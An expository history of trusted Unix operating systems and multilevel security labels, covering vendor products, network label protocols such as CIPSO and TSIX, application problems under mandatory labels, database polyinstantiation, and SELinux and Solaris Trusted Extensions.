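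| HP HP-UX BLS and CMW | B1 for BLS; CMW in evaluation in 1996 | 1990s | HP also used the CMW inside Virtual Vault and a firewall |
| Digital ULTRIX MLS+, Digital Unix MLS+ | B1 for ULTRIX MLS+ | 1990s | Compaq bought Digital in 1998; HP later phased out its Unix |
| SecureWare CMW+, also sold by SCO | SCO withdrew one version from evaluation and had not submitted the next by 1996 | 1990s | SCO sold its Unix business in 2001 |
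| IBM AIX CMW | European B1 equivalent | Mid-1990s | By 1996 IBM supported it only in Europe |
| Harris CMW | None for the CMW | Early 1990s | Harris dropped it for a B1 product, CyberGuard |
| Silicon Graphics Trusted IRIX | B1 | 1990s to mid-2000s | Ended with the company's Unix line |
| Data General DG/UX with B2 option | Designed for B2 | Mid-1990s | EMC bought the company in 1999 and dropped its computers |
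| Cray Trusted UNICOS | B1 | 1990s | Cray later moved its supercomputers to Linux |

### Testing the explanations

Late releases probably hurt sales in the mid-1990s, when Trusted Solaris 1.2 was a generation behind the standard system. HP took six to nine months to add its security features to each new release and advertised this as faster than its competitors. But Sun had cut its delay to about nine months by 2000, and there is no sign that sales rose sharply. American certification does not seem to have been decisive either. Digital and HP had NSA ratings and Sun did not, yet Trusted Solaris outlasted both companies' labeled desktops.

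A lack of applications explains weak sales better in the early years than in the later ones, because Sun had largely solved that problem in Trusted Solaris 2.5, at least for programs that did not require root. Price alone does not explain much either. In 1996 Sun charged $995 per copy and claimed to undercut competitors by as much as $2,000, but its sales were still disappointing a year later.

The small market is the strongest explanation. At $995 per copy, Sun would have had to sell about 50,000 copies to recover $50 million, even if they had cost nothing to produce and support. SCO's three programs would have bought about 8,000 copies in total if all their plans had worked out. Sun did not need to recover everything from licenses, since it could also earn money from servers, support and workstations, but the gap is still large.

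Sun put the worldwide CMW market at about $100 million in 1996. At prices between $995 and $3,000, that would be at least 33,000 copies a year, far more than the known programs were buying, so the estimate probably includes hardware and services. IBM's representative thought CMW was "not a market destined for a big future".

Businesses had little reason to buy trusted Unix systems. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) points out that a company can usually recover from a leaked secret by spending money, whereas a military service may not be able to restore the value of a stealth aircraft once an enemy knows how to find it. A company will therefore pay much less than a military service will to prevent leaks.

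Cheap commodity hardware hurt the trusted Unix market in two ways. It let agencies give people a separate computer for each classification, as Lipner noted, and it weakened the Unix vendors. Apple, Digital, Silicon Graphics and Data General all eventually abandoned their standard versions of Unix, in most cases for reasons unrelated to labels, and the labeled versions could not survive without them.

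By 2003, vendors of commodity systems were also seeking certificates. CRN reports that Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in October 2002. The certificate did not cover labels, but buyers who needed only an assurance level no longer had to choose a specialized system.

The separate code base made the small market more expensive to serve, because Sun had to adapt, test and certify each new release a second time. In 2003, a manager at Sun's partner Trusted Computer Solutions predicted that the separate product would disappear and that standard Solaris would take over its features. *Sun's Trusted Solaris 10 Coming This Year* (Singer, 2005) reported that Sun still planned a separate edition for military networks as late as February 2005. A year later, Sun Microsystems' *Sun Announces Plan for Trusted Extensions for Solaris 10* announced that labels would instead be an addition to the standard system.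 The extensions became part of the November 2006 release of Solaris 10. *Using Data Sensitivity To Control Access* (Thacker, 2006) stated that they could run all Solaris applications.

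## Labels on network traffic between hosts

A kernel keeps labels in its own tables, so data leaves the machine without its label. If an analyst working at the Secret level sends a file to another workstation, the receiving kernel gets packets containing data and addresses. Unless the packets also carry the label, the kernel cannot distinguish Secret data from Unclassified data.

The packet header in IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol (IP), can hold up to 40 bytes of options, and one of the original options was a security label. The Defense Department's revised version, IPSO, was meant to support the BLACKER encryption devices, according to *Common Architecture Label IPv6 Security Option (CALIPSO)* (StJohns, Atkinson and Thomas, 2009). IPSO suited only American military classifications. Vendors of labeled Unix wanted a more general format, so their Trusted Systems Interoperability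 Group developed the Commercial IP Security Option (CIPSO) from work by Gary Winiger of Sun.

### Encoding a label in CIPSO

*Commercial IP Security Option (CIPSO 2.2)* (1992), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, sets out the format. Packets carry levels and categories as numbers, and a 32-bit number called the domain of interpretation (DOI) identifies the table that defines them.

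Suppose DOI 5 assigns level 2 to Secret, category 1 to Nuclear and category 10 to Crypto. The label Secret {Nuclear, Crypto} then takes 12 bytes:

| Field | Value | Bytes (hexadecimal) |
|---|---|---|
| Option type | 134, for CIPSO | 86 |
| Option length | 12 bytes | 0C |
| DOI | 5 | 00 00 00 05 |
| Tag type | 1, for a category bitmap | 01 |
| Tag length | 6 bytes | 06 |
| Alignment | Always 0 | 00 |
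| Level | 2, Secret | 02 |
| Category bitmap | 1 and 10 | 40 20 |

Each bit in the map stands for one category, and the bits are numbered from 0 at the left. Category 1 sets the second bit of the first byte, 01000000, which is 40 in hexadecimal. Category 10 sets the third bit of the second byte, 00100000, or 20. The sender normally leaves off zero bytes at the end.

The fields before the bitmap take 10 bytes. That leaves at most 30 of the 40 bytes for categories, or 240 bits, so the bitmap can represent only categories 0 to 239. The draft has two other tags for larger sets. One lists up to 15 individual categories, numbered as high as 65,534, and the other lists up to seven ranges. A label with 16 scattered categories numbered above 239 fits none of these formats, and the system has to discard the packet. Every CIPSO system had to support the bitmap, but the other tags were optional, so a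 site with equipment from several vendors could rely on only 240 categories.

Hosts also have to agree on which number represents each sensitivity level. SGI (Silicon Graphics) gives an example in its administrator's guide to Trusted IRIX/CMW. Group A uses 20 for Secret, while group B uses 20 for Confidential and 30 for Secret. If someone connects the two networks without a translation table, Secret data from group A arrives in group B as Confidential. To prevent this, each packet carries a domain of interpretation (DOI), which identifies the numbering its label uses. A host must discard a packet with a DOI it does not recognize, and a gateway between two domains must be able to translate the labels.

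After reading the label, a host compares it with the range that the administrator has set for that network connection and discards any traffic whose label is outside the range. A host running Trusted IRIX then compares the label with that of the receiving application, much as it would for a local file.

### Why CIPSO never became a standard

The IETF working group on CIPSO started in March 1991. The group planned to submit the specification that July as a Proposed Standard, the first formal step in standardization, according to the IETF's *Concluded WG Commercial Internet Protocol Security Option (cipso)*.

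Router makers wanted a simpler format. Michael StJohns proposed one without tags, which routers could process more easily but which allowed less choice of security policy. *CIPSO Minutes* (Sharp 1991) records that the members voted nine to four to postpone the proposal. A year later, StJohns had submitted a rival draft called "Son of IPSO". A representative of the router maker Cisco said that the company had been about to adopt CIPSO when the rival draft appeared, and that it was now waiting for a decision.

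The second set of minutes, Sharp (1992), in *Minutes of the Commercial Internet Protocol Security Option Working Group (CIPSO)*, lists four unresolved disputes:

- whether the first bytes should match IPSO, which might help older equipment but could tie CIPSO to American military policy
- whether three tag formats were too many
- whether organizations could define private tags, which would let them hide classified formats but might stop systems from communicating
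- whether the specification should cover how labels pass between the network software and applications

Ron Sharp of AT&T, who chaired the IETF's CIPSO working group, warned that vendors would go on shipping CIPSO without a standard, and they did. According to the *Minutes of the Commercial Internet Protocol Security Option Working Group (CIPSO)* (Sharp, 1993), the specification was still not a Proposed Standard in March 1993, although more than ten companies had implemented an earlier version. The IETF closed the group two years later.

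The minutes include reasons for the delay but not for the closure. The vendors' success probably contributed to the closure, because companies with working products had little reason to redesign them for router makers. CIPSO became a de facto standard among trusted operating systems, as Moore notes in the source code of the Linux version (*CIPSO*, 2006).

Government standards did not last either. NIST's *Standard Security Label for Information Transfer* (1994), which supplied extra tag types for Linux, was withdrawn in October 2015. According to Richter's *Specifications for managing labels on sockets* (2001), the Defense Department had expected a military standard to replace CIPSO in some systems, but that standard was apparently canceled in March 2001.

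### TSIX and the sender's identity

A CIPSO label shows how sensitive the data is, but not who sent it or what privileges the sending process had. A file server needs the user's identity for its discretionary access check, and an audit trail must record it to show who was responsible.

The Trusted Systems Information Exchange (TSIX) also carried these attributes, including user and process identifiers, privileges, integrity labels and the information labels of compartmented mode workstations. In *tsix*, a 1999 mailing-list thread, SGI engineer Schaufler traced TSIX to a protocol that the DIA had specified for those workstations but that proved impossible to implement. SecureWare worked with the agency on a revised version, sold it to other vendors, and later gave control of the specification to the interoperability group.

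According to SGI's guide, two TSIX hosts communicate as follows:

1. They perform a handshake and, for each attribute, agree on a mapping that both of them have.
2. The sending system takes the text form of each attribute, such as TOP SECRET or an account name, and converts it to a 32-bit token.
3. It puts a header with the attributes in front of the user's data. For TCP, the protocol used for most connections, the hosts exchange the full set when they connect. For UDP, which has no connections, the attributes accompany every packet.
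4. The receiving system removes the header, converts the attributes to its own values and fills any gaps with defaults. If a required attribute is still missing, it drops the packet or closes the connection.

Two hosts can use different numbers for Secret, or different account names for the same person. Privileges are harder to translate because each vendor divided them differently, and SGI recommended using defaults for them.

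The translation also added a point of failure. On Data General's DG/UX, a separate server program handled the translation. If it stopped, the machine refused all new network sessions, according to Data General's *dn6*.

### What the vendors' tests showed

The vendors tested CIPSO more successfully than TSIX. They planned a trial for September 1992 in Minneapolis, with Cray as host and a test plan by Aaron Schuman of SGI. They chose telnet, a remote login program, because every implementation had it. A telnet session can show that two systems read each other's labels, but it is a weak test of large category sets or of translation between domains. Sharp reported in 1993 that CIPSO had passed interoperability testing but did not name the companies.

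TSIX had less support from the start. The DIA sent the documents for SecureWare's version, MaxSix, to 22 vendors, and by July 1992 only IBM and Digital had commented. A vendors' working group voted five to none, with four abstentions, against forwarding a MaxSix profile (Barlow, 1992, *Minutes of the Trusted Sessions Working Group (TSESS)*). Its members wanted to see which proposal the agency chose, because writing a profile for each would not produce a single standard.

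Several vendors later shipped TSIX, including Hewlett-Packard, SGI and Digital. Digital's product description (DEC) lists it among the network features of MLS+. In 1999, Pace wrote in the *tsix* thread that nobody had tried Hewlett-Packard's version with other vendors' systems in a long time. In the same thread, Habibulin quoted Schaufler as saying that everyone used TSIX "slightly differently". An SGI engineer believed that tests between platforms had succeeded, but he was not a specialist in the subject (Offer (2000), in *TrustedBSD Extensions Project (fwd)*).

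Oracle's *Trusted Solaris 8 Release Notes* state that TSIX "does not work" and tell customers to use Sun's own protocol instead. When Sun moved labels into standard Solaris, it dropped both of these protocols and kept CIPSO, according to Oracle's *Solaris Trusted Extensions Transition Guide*. Different vendors' systems could therefore exchange labels, but probably could not rely on exchanging identities and privileges.

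### Forged labels and hosts without labels

Nothing in a CIPSO option proves that the label is genuine. In the 12-byte example, anyone who can alter the packet can change the level from 02 to 00 and recalculate the header's checksum, which uses no secret key. The receiving kernel would then treat Secret data as Unclassified. A hostile machine could also put any label on its own packets. Every host that may send labels, and the network between them, therefore has to be trusted.

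SGI required customers to physically secure the cables and connection points. StJohns and colleagues describe typical multilevel networks as isolated from the internet and housed in rooms or buildings that may have armed guards. They say everyone who can reach an unencrypted link on these networks is cleared for all the data on it. A site that cannot control the whole network needs cryptography to prevent changes to the labels and to keep outsiders from reading the data.

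Ordinary networks also often slow or drop labeled packets, which carry their labels in IP options. Fast routers forward packets with specialized chips that work best on simple headers of fixed length. Many send packets with options to a slower processor or drop them. Firewalls often block these packets because attackers have misused other IP options, such as the one that lets a sender choose the route. StJohns and colleagues identify the tags in an earlier IPv4 label format as an obstacle to checking labels at full network speed, which was the complaint about CIPSO in 1991. They knew of no multilevel network that used a commercial firewall.

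Most sites also had printers, servers or PCs that could not handle labels. The administrator gives each such host, or its whole network, a default label. If the default for a network of ordinary PCs is Secret, the labeled system treats everything from those PCs as Secret and sends them only data that a Secret host may receive. A gateway can add the label to packets leaving that network and remove it from packets entering.

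The default label for an unlabeled machine has to cover the most sensitive data on it, so an unclassified memo from a Secret PC arrives labeled Secret. The default also depends on the sender's address or network connection. Trusted IRIX looks for an entry for the exact address, then for progressively larger networks. An intruder who can use a Secret machine's address may therefore get its label, unless other controls prevent it.

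### Labels for IPv6 and encrypted connections

The designers of IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, expected encryption to make explicit labels unnecessary. That holds if each encrypted connection has one label. But some programs, such as distributed file systems, send data with several labels over a single session, so the receiver needs a label on each packet.

CALIPSO, which StJohns and colleagues published as RFC 5570 in July 2009, is an option for labeling IPv6 packets. The IETF had filed a draft under the name "sipso", the abbreviation for StJohns's 1992 rival to CIPSO. RFC 5570 is an informational document, not an internet standard. In an attached note, the IETF's leadership discouraged this kind of option in general, accepted it for closed networks, and called it unsuitable for the public internet. Solaris 11.2 supports CALIPSO alongside CIPSO, according to Oracle's *Trusted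 Extensions Configuration and Administration*.

Labeled IPsec extends IPsec, the standard system for encrypting and authenticating IP packets. Two hosts first negotiate a security association, a set of keys and settings for traffic in one direction, and labeled IPsec assigns the label to that association instead of putting it in the packet header. Each packet carries a number that identifies the association, which the receiver uses to look up the label. An attacker without the keys cannot move a packet to an association with a lower label. Linux has included labeled IPsec since version 2.6.16, in 2006. It suits connections between Linux machines, but older systems that support only CIPSO cannot use it.

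### CIPSO in Linux

Paul Moore of Hewlett-Packard proposed adding the Commercial IP Security Option (CIPSO) to Linux in 2006. His NetLabel software puts labels on outgoing packets, reads them on incoming ones and passes them to a security module such as SELinux, which decides whether to allow access.

Some Linux developers objected to supporting CIPSO. In the discussion *A Proposal for CIPSO on Linux*, chris considered compatibility with existing networks the only compelling argument for CIPSO, and thought the overhead of processing every packet outweighed it. Miller (2006), who maintained the Linux networking code, warned in a mailing-list reply that the code would remain and need maintenance even after users had moved to something better.

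As Miller predicted, the code has stayed, and developers still maintain it. In August 2025, Schaufler (2025), in *lsm*, changed how the kernel selects the security module whose labels it reports. Related work extended NetLabel's audit records to cover several modules at once. The kernel's documentation still includes the expired 1992 IETF draft.

Attackers can also target the code that reads labels from network packets. In 2020 developers fixed a flaw, CVE-2020-10711, that let a remote sender crash some Linux machines with a CIPSO packet whose category map was empty. In June 2025 they fixed another crash bug in the CALIPSO code. Turning off labels on machines that do not need them reduces this exposure.

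Smack, a simpler Linux security module that Schaufler wrote, also uses CIPSO. Its labels are text strings, and it normally encodes short ones directly in the category bits, so a system from another vendor needs a mapping to interpret them. For IPv6, Smack had two other mechanisms in 2019, neither of which resembled CALIPSO's packet labels. One kept a table of labels by port number, which identifies a program's network connection. In *Replacing IPv6 port labeling with CALIPSO in Smack*, Schaufler (2019) proposed using CALIPSO so that both versions of IP would work the same way, and expected little difficulty because NetLabel already contained most of the necessary code.

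## Why applications broke under mandatory labels

Most Unix programs are written on the assumption that if they can read a file, they can also write small records near it, such as a lock, a log entry or a list of recent documents. Mandatory labels separate these permissions. A Top Secret process can read nearly everything on the machine but can write only at Top Secret, so programs may work worse for a user with a high clearance than for one with a lower clearance.

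### Where ordinary programs fail

Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, no single label lets programs at two levels both read and write a shared directory. Conventional Unix programs keep their scratch files in one such directory, /tmp, and creating a file there counts as writing to the directory. If /tmp is Unclassified, a compiler running at Secret cannot create its scratch file. If the administrator raises /tmp to Secret, the compiler works, but Unclassified programs can no longer read the directory and Top Secret programs still cannot write to it.

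Locks cause trouble even for programs that only read. Suppose a Top Secret planning program reads a Secret supply table that clerks update during the day. The program would normally create a lock file beside the table to prevent changes while it reads, but the kernel blocks this because creating a lock that the clerks' programs can detect is a write to a lower label. Allowing it would open a covert channel. Instead, the table can have a version number, which the planning program checks before and after reading. If the number has changed, the program starts again. This leaks nothing, but it requires rewriting both programs, and frequent updates can delay the reader indefinitely.

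A shared log fails too. If the log is labeled Secret, Top Secret processes cannot add entries. If it has the highest label, some systems let lower processes append to it without reading it, but the people running those processes cannot read their own error messages.

Mail combines several of these problems. A traditional Unix mailbox is a single file, and a Secret mailbox cannot accept Top Secret messages. The site can give each user one mailbox per label. A user working at Top Secret can then read all her mail, but she cannot delete a Secret message or mark it as read until she logs in at Secret, because that would change a Secret file.

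Saving a document can fail for the same reason. An analyst logs in at Top Secret to consult a report, then opens her Secret memo to add a harmless sentence. The kernel lets her editor read the memo but not save it, and some editors report this only after she has finished typing. Similarly, according to Cryptosmith, if an administrator installs a program while working at Top Secret, the program gets a Top Secret label and users with lower clearances cannot see it.

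File names can reveal classified information too. If a Top Secret file named "invasion-12-may" is in a Secret directory and its name is visible there, Secret users learn much of the plan. The system could hide the name, but a Secret user may then try to create a file with that name. Refusing the request reveals that a hidden file exists, while granting it in the usual way overwrites Top Secret data. The system can avoid both problems only by keeping two files with the same name.

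### ADEPT-50's rising label

The analyst could not save her memo because her label was fixed at login. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built for an IBM System/360, let a user's label rise during the session. The Pentagon used ADEPT-50 for classified databases during the Vietnam War. Schaefer, who wrote a formal description of the system's security rules in 1967, traveled to the Pentagon almost weekly to help convert the data.

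A new or modified file received a level that covered every file the user had opened in the session. Its access list included only people who were on the lists of all those files. Suppose a user named Baker opens three files in turn:

| File Baker opens | Its level | Its access list | What a new file would now get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | Confidential | Adams, Baker, Clark | Confidential; Adams, Baker, Clark |
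| Airlift schedule | Secret | Baker, Clark | Secret; Baker, Clark |
| Target list | Top Secret | Baker, Davis | Top Secret; Baker |

If Baker then writes a note about lunch, the note is Top Secret and nobody else can open it. Schaefer recalls that the policy confused and frustrated users, and that the worst problem was files becoming inaccessible once a user had closed them. Under the rules he describes, authors should usually have kept access to their own files, so the lockout probably affected their colleagues most.

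He recalled this decades later and gave no counts, but the rules make the problem very likely. Each file a user opens can raise the level or shorten the list, and nothing reverses this during the session. The Pentagon and part of the intelligence community accepted the system anyway, and it remained in use well into the 1970s. Compartmented mode workstations later had a label that rose in the same way, but it did not control access, so it could not lock anyone out.

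### One path, several directories

Polyinstantiation solves the shared-directory problem by keeping several objects under one name. In Trusted Solaris, /tmp could be a "multilevel directory" containing a hidden directory for each label in use. When a process opened /tmp, the kernel redirected it to the hidden directory for its label.

Linux can do something similar with pam_namespace, a module that runs at login. It gives the session a private view of the file system and places a separate directory over /tmp. With the module's "level" setting, the directory depends on both the user's name and the session's label.

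On either system, a user with one session at Secret and another at Top Secret sees the following:

| Action | Secret session | Top Secret session |
|---|---|---|
| Save /tmp/draft | Creates a Secret file | Creates a different, Top Secret file |
| List /tmp | Shows the Secret draft | Shows the Top Secret draft |
| Delete /tmp/draft | Leaves the Top Secret draft in place | Leaves the Secret draft in place |

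An unmodified compiler now works at both labels. But if the user saves a file in /tmp at Secret and then switches to Top Secret, the file seems to have disappeared, even though the rules allow her to read it. Trusted Solaris had a longer path name for reaching the lower copy, but ordinary programs did not use it. Polyinstantiation therefore suits scratch files better than files people want to keep or share. In a home directory, for example, a change to the editor's settings at Secret would have no effect at Top Secret.

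### Two rows for one flight

Databases have the same problem with keys, the values that identify their rows. In guidance for the National Computer Security Center, Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996) give the example of a flight with a Top Secret cargo. Ground staff cleared to Secret need to know the route, and they may see the cargo as they load it. An empty cargo field would make them curious, so the database gives them a cover story. Each value has its own label, S for Secret or TS for Top Secret:

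| Flight | Origin | Destination | Cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 007 (S) | Roswell (S) | Area 51 (S) | Pieces of a weather balloon (S) |
| 007 (S) | Roswell (S) | Area 51 (S) | Pieces of an alien spacecraft (TS) |

A Secret user sees only the first row, while a Top Secret user sees both.

Such pairs can also arise by accident. Suppose an officer enters the real cargo first, and a Secret clerk then fills in what looks like an empty field. Overwriting the field would destroy the real value, and refusing the clerk's entry would reveal that one exists. A Top Secret user who wants to correct a Secret value has a similar problem. Changing it in place would be a write down, and raising its label would make it vanish from the Secret users' view, which would also leak information. Forbidding all such corrections would be impractical. Keeping both values avoids these leaks.

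However, the database may then have no correct description of the flight. Suppose it labels whole rows instead of single values, and a clerk with a Secret clearance changes the destination to Edwards. The Secret row now has the new destination and the false cargo, while the Top Secret row has the real cargo and the old destination. Blaustein and colleagues warn that such cases arise easily. The software cannot safely copy the new destination into the Top Secret row, because the change might be part of the cover story.

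Joins, which combine rows from different tables, make this worse. Suppose a second table assigns flight 007 a regular loading crew at Secret and a special crew at Top Secret. A Top Secret user who joins the tables by flight number gets 2 × 2 = 4 rows for one aircraft, including one in which the regular crew loads the spacecraft. A third table with two rows for the flight would raise the total to eight. The query could require matching labels, but it would then omit the real cargo whenever the crew table had only a Secret row.

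### The dispute among database researchers

Sandhu and Jajodia (1992), in *Eliminating Polyinstantiation Securely*, reported that some researchers considered polyinstantiation fundamentally incompatible with data integrity, and that others disagreed about how to define it. The Orange Book required secrecy but not this kind of integrity, so a vendor could pass an evaluation with a database that contained contradictory rows. The official guidance did not require polyinstantiation as long as the product dealt with the leaks in some way. Jajodia and Sandhu (1991), in *Toward a Multilevel Secure Relational Data Model*, found no clear consensus even on what a multilevel relational database was.

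Another objection was that such a database gives its users false information. Sandhu and Jajodia replied in *Restricted Polyinstantiation* (1990) that a disciplined designer can use the technique truthfully, but they conceded that it "can be terribly misused".

One truthful alternative is to put "restricted" in the Secret cargo field. Someone working at Secret enters it first, so no information flows down, and a Top Secret user then adds the real value. The clerk learns that the cargo is restricted but not what it is, and has no empty field to fill in by mistake. To keep keys from colliding, a site can reserve a separate range of flight numbers for each level. For sites that want cover stories, Sandhu and Jajodia propose in *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories* that the database store a second value only when a user explicitly asks for one.

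These alternatives are better than automatic polyinstantiation for most records, because they prevent unintended contradictions. They do not help when even a record's existence is secret. The database must then contain a false version, and someone has to keep it plausible as the facts change.

### The Military Message Experiment

From May 1977 to September 1979, a Navy trial tested labels in daily office work at the US Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii. Operations staff used SIGMA, a program for reading, drafting and sending military messages. SIGMA ran on an ordinary operating system with no security kernel, but its interface followed the rules as if there were one, so the trial could show how labels affected people's work before a suitable kernel existed.

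An officer may need to send an Unclassified reply to a Secret message. One preliminary design followed the \*-property strictly, so the automatic reply function, which fills in the addressees and subject, could not produce a reply at a lower level than the original. *Military Message Experiment* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) reports that users found this unacceptable. The designers added a trusted process that could write down under controlled conditions.

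*Design of a Message Processing System for a Multilevel Secure Environment* (Ames and Oestreicher, 1978) describes how SIGMA divided work among processes. Each user had an Unclassified process that handled most commands, one process for each classified level she could use, and the trusted process. This made searching difficult. A search of a Secret message file had to run at Secret, so the list of results was also Secret, even if it included Unclassified messages. To edit one of those messages, the user would have had to read its number on the screen and retype it at Unclassified.

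Ames and Oestreicher reasoned that the user would then be moving the information to a lower level herself. They let the trusted process pass the number instead, in a fixed format and only after she pressed a special key. The same process passed error reports explaining why a command had failed from the classified processes to the Unclassified one, which had no other way to receive them. When a user lowered the classification of a text, the trusted process displayed it 19 lines at a time for her to confirm, then logged the change.

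The system was otherwise usable. Wilson and colleagues concluded from interviews and observation that the restrictions were tolerable and did not make the system less useful or convenient. None of the users minded choosing a classification before writing a message, and only a few objected to reviewing text before downgrading it. The experiment is therefore evidence against a strict version of the rules, but not against labeled mail in general.

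Few users understood the security model, and many found the confirmation keys an unnecessary bother. Most of the staff who received the original training had left, and everyone worked in a Top Secret area, where labels seemed less important. This was also a security problem, because Ames and Oestreicher had expected users to limit how much data moved to lower classification levels and to notice unreasonable requests. Someone who presses a key without knowing why still limits the amount, but is unlikely to notice a suspicious request.

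### A model built on the application

In 1984 Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and John McLean proposed a security model for military message systems. The model described what staff did with messages instead of treating much of that work as an exception to general rules. *Specifications for Three Members of the Military Message System (MMS) Family* (Heitmeyer and Cornwell, 1985) shows how the model would work.

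An object, such as a message's subject line, has one classification. A container, such as a message or a file of messages, has its own classification and can hold items with lower ones. Some containers are marked "Container Clearance Required". A user with a Secret clearance may read a Secret message inside a Top Secret file only if the file lacks this mark. Lowering a classification requires the downgrader role, and sending a formal message requires the releaser role.

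Smaller labeled units also reduce the need to downgrade. SIGMA labeled whole messages, so a user who copied an Unclassified paragraph from a Secret message had to downgrade it. In the most advanced of Heitmeyer and Cornwell's three systems, each paragraph can have its own label, and copies of the paragraph keep that label, but the system has to store and check many more labels.

In *An Experience Modeling Critical Requirements* (1994), Payne, Moore and Mihelcic report that nobody built a trustworthy version of the message system, so its practical value remained uncertain. They applied the same approach to a device that encrypts the text of messages but leaves addresses readable for routing. Their experience was favorable, but the device had no direct human users and only two kinds of data to keep apart, so it was a much easier case than an office mail system.

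### What each exemption adds to the TCB

The trusted process solved SIGMA's worst problems, but to certify the system, evaluators would have had to examine more than the process's four functions. Ames and Oestreicher wanted proof that a privileged program ran only programs also known to work properly, so evaluators would also have had to check any shared code it called. The terminal had to separate the contents of windows at different levels, which added 32 kilobytes of terminal software to the trusted computing base (TCB).

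The exemption was still small compared with trusting the whole application. Wilson and colleagues estimated that programs like SIGMA contained about half a million instructions, far too many to verify. The designers split the application, which kept most of this code outside the TCB.

Database designers have a similar choice. A database program that stores rows of every label together must be a trusted subject, and a flaw in the code that finds and sorts rows can leak Top Secret data. If the program instead keeps the rows for each label in separate files, the kernel can control access to them and the program needs no exemption, but queries that cover several labels have to combine the files each time.

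Many of the failures in ordinary programs can be fixed without trusted subjects. Separate directories are enough for scratch files, and version numbers can replace many locks. Moving information to a lower level always requires an exemption, and a person or a filter still has to judge the content correctly, as with guards and pasting between windows.

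## Labels in Linux and Solaris, and their certificates

Sun found it expensive to maintain Trusted Solaris, a labeled operating system, alongside ordinary Solaris. In the 2000s the developers of Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris instead built mandatory access control into their standard products, so customers could turn labels on when they needed them. Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Solaris earned certificates for their labeling in 2007 and 2008.

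### Type enforcement, from LOCK to Linux

The Linux version came from research at the NSA, where some researchers had concluded that levels and categories were too limited. Loscocco and Smalley argue in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* that the traditional rules do little to protect data integrity or restrict each program to the access it needs. The rules also depend on trusted subjects.

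The NSA's alternative was type enforcement, which LOCK's developers had invented. Every process runs in a domain, every object has a type, and a table lists what each domain may do to each type. Suppose a guard has three programs and two types of message:

| Domain | Incoming messages | Approved messages |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Write | No access |
| Filter | Read | Write |
| Sender | No access | Read |

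The sender can't read incoming messages, so a message can leave only after the filter has handled it. Secrecy levels alone can't enforce this order. The table also limits the damage if an attacker takes over the receiver, because the receiver can't approve or send messages.

The NSA and Secure Computing Corporation, the company that built LOCK, added type enforcement to the Mach microkernel in 1992 and 1993, according to the University of Utah's *Flask*. They called this system DTMach and its successor DTOS. They then worked with the university to move the design to another research system, where it became known as Flask. The NSA built Flask into Linux and released it as Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) in December 2000. High assurance was not a goal of the research, although the teams used formal methods to check the design.

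Flask separates the policy from its enforcement. A part of the kernel called the security server interprets labels and decides what to allow. The code that manages files, processes and network connections stores only a number for each label and enforces the security server's decisions. Developers can therefore change the label format or the rules without rewriting the rest of the kernel. A cache holds recent decisions, so most checks don't need an extra function call.

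An administrator can also load a new policy while the system is running. SELinux checks permissions again when a process reads or writes a file that is already open, so a stricter policy takes effect immediately. In the early version, however, a new policy did not cut off access to files that a program had already mapped into its memory.

### Hooks in the standard kernel

The NSA presented SELinux to the Linux kernel developers in 2001. Several other projects were also offering security extensions, and Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, did not want to choose among them. He asked for a general framework that would let people change the security model by loading a different module. The framework also had to be simple, efficient and require few changes to the kernel.

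*Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting framework. Its developers inserted hooks, which are calls to the security module, just before the points where the kernel accesses an object. Checking requests as they entered the kernel would have required no changes to the kernel, but a program might then have altered its request between the check and the access. MIT's auditors had found the same type of flaw in Multics.

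Most hooks can only deny access. The kernel checks the ordinary permissions first and calls the module only if they allow the request. This kept the number of hooks down, but a module could not replace Linux's discretionary rules with its own.

Linux 2.6, released in December 2003, included both the framework and SELinux, so a company that wanted labels no longer had to maintain its own version of the kernel. The NSA, Red Hat and volunteer developers did much of the preparation together, according to CentOS's *Brief Background and History of SELinux*. Torvalds still declined to choose a single security module, and later kernels added others, including Smack and AppArmor.

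In 2003, the TrustedBSD project, led by Robert Watson, added a framework of hooks to FreeBSD 5.0, a free Unix system, with modules for the Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules. Apple adopted the framework in Mac OS X 10.5 in 2007 and later used it in the iPhone's operating system. Apple's own modules confine apps to their own data and check that code carries a valid signature, but they do not enforce clearances.

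### One access decision in SELinux

SELinux can enforce levels as well as types. Red Hat's *Using Multi-Level Security (MLS)* gives this example of a process label: user_u:user_r:user_t:s1. Its four parts are:

- user_u, an SELinux identity, which is separate from the ordinary Linux account
- user_r, the role
- user_t, the type, which for a process is its domain
- s1, the sensitivity level

Red Hat's MLS policy has 16 levels, from s0 to s15, and a label can also include categories. Like Multics, the policy bans blind writing upward, so a process may write only at its own level.

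Suppose a site uses s1 for Confidential and s2 for Secret. An analyst working at s2 opens one of her own s1 files in an editor, which requests permission to read and write:

1. The kernel finds the file and checks the ordinary permissions. She owns the file, so they allow the request.
2. A hook passes the request to SELinux, which looks in its cache for a decision on these two labels. If there is none, the security server works one out.
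3. The type rules let user_t read and write user_home_t, the type of files in home directories.
4. The level rules let s2 read s1 but not write to it.
5. SELinux refuses the request. If the editor tries again and asks only to read, the request succeeds.

The analyst therefore has the same trouble saving a lower-level file as users of earlier systems did. A security administrator can install an extra module that raises a file to the user's current level when the user modifies it, much as ADEPT-50 did. Red Hat warns that the file returns to its default level if someone runs restorecon, a routine command for repairing labels. This would accidentally downgrade a file that now contains Secret text.

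Logging in as root does not by itself give access to Top Secret files. However, the system administrator's role includes the security administrator's powers by default, so one person can both run the machine and change the policy. A site has to disable a module to get the separation that class B3 required.

SELinux also has trusted subjects. Some programs need to cross levels, so the policy marks their types with attributes that override the level rules. These programs still have to be trustworthy, but the attributes are an improvement on a general privilege because an auditor can list every program with an override and the type rules still restrict what each one can reach.

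### A zone for each label

Sun replaced the separate Trusted Solaris with Solaris Trusted Extensions, which it added to standard Solaris 10. Trusted Extensions uses Solaris's existing zones, or containers, which share a kernel but have their own files and processes. It assigns one label to each zone, so a Secret process runs in the Secret zone. Administrators work in a separate global zone.

This arrangement solves some of the problems that labels caused for ordinary programs. Each zone has its own /tmp, for example, which avoids conflicts over scratch files. To let users read down, an administrator can share a lower zone's files with a higher zone as read-only. The desktop displayed windows from several zones together, each with its label.

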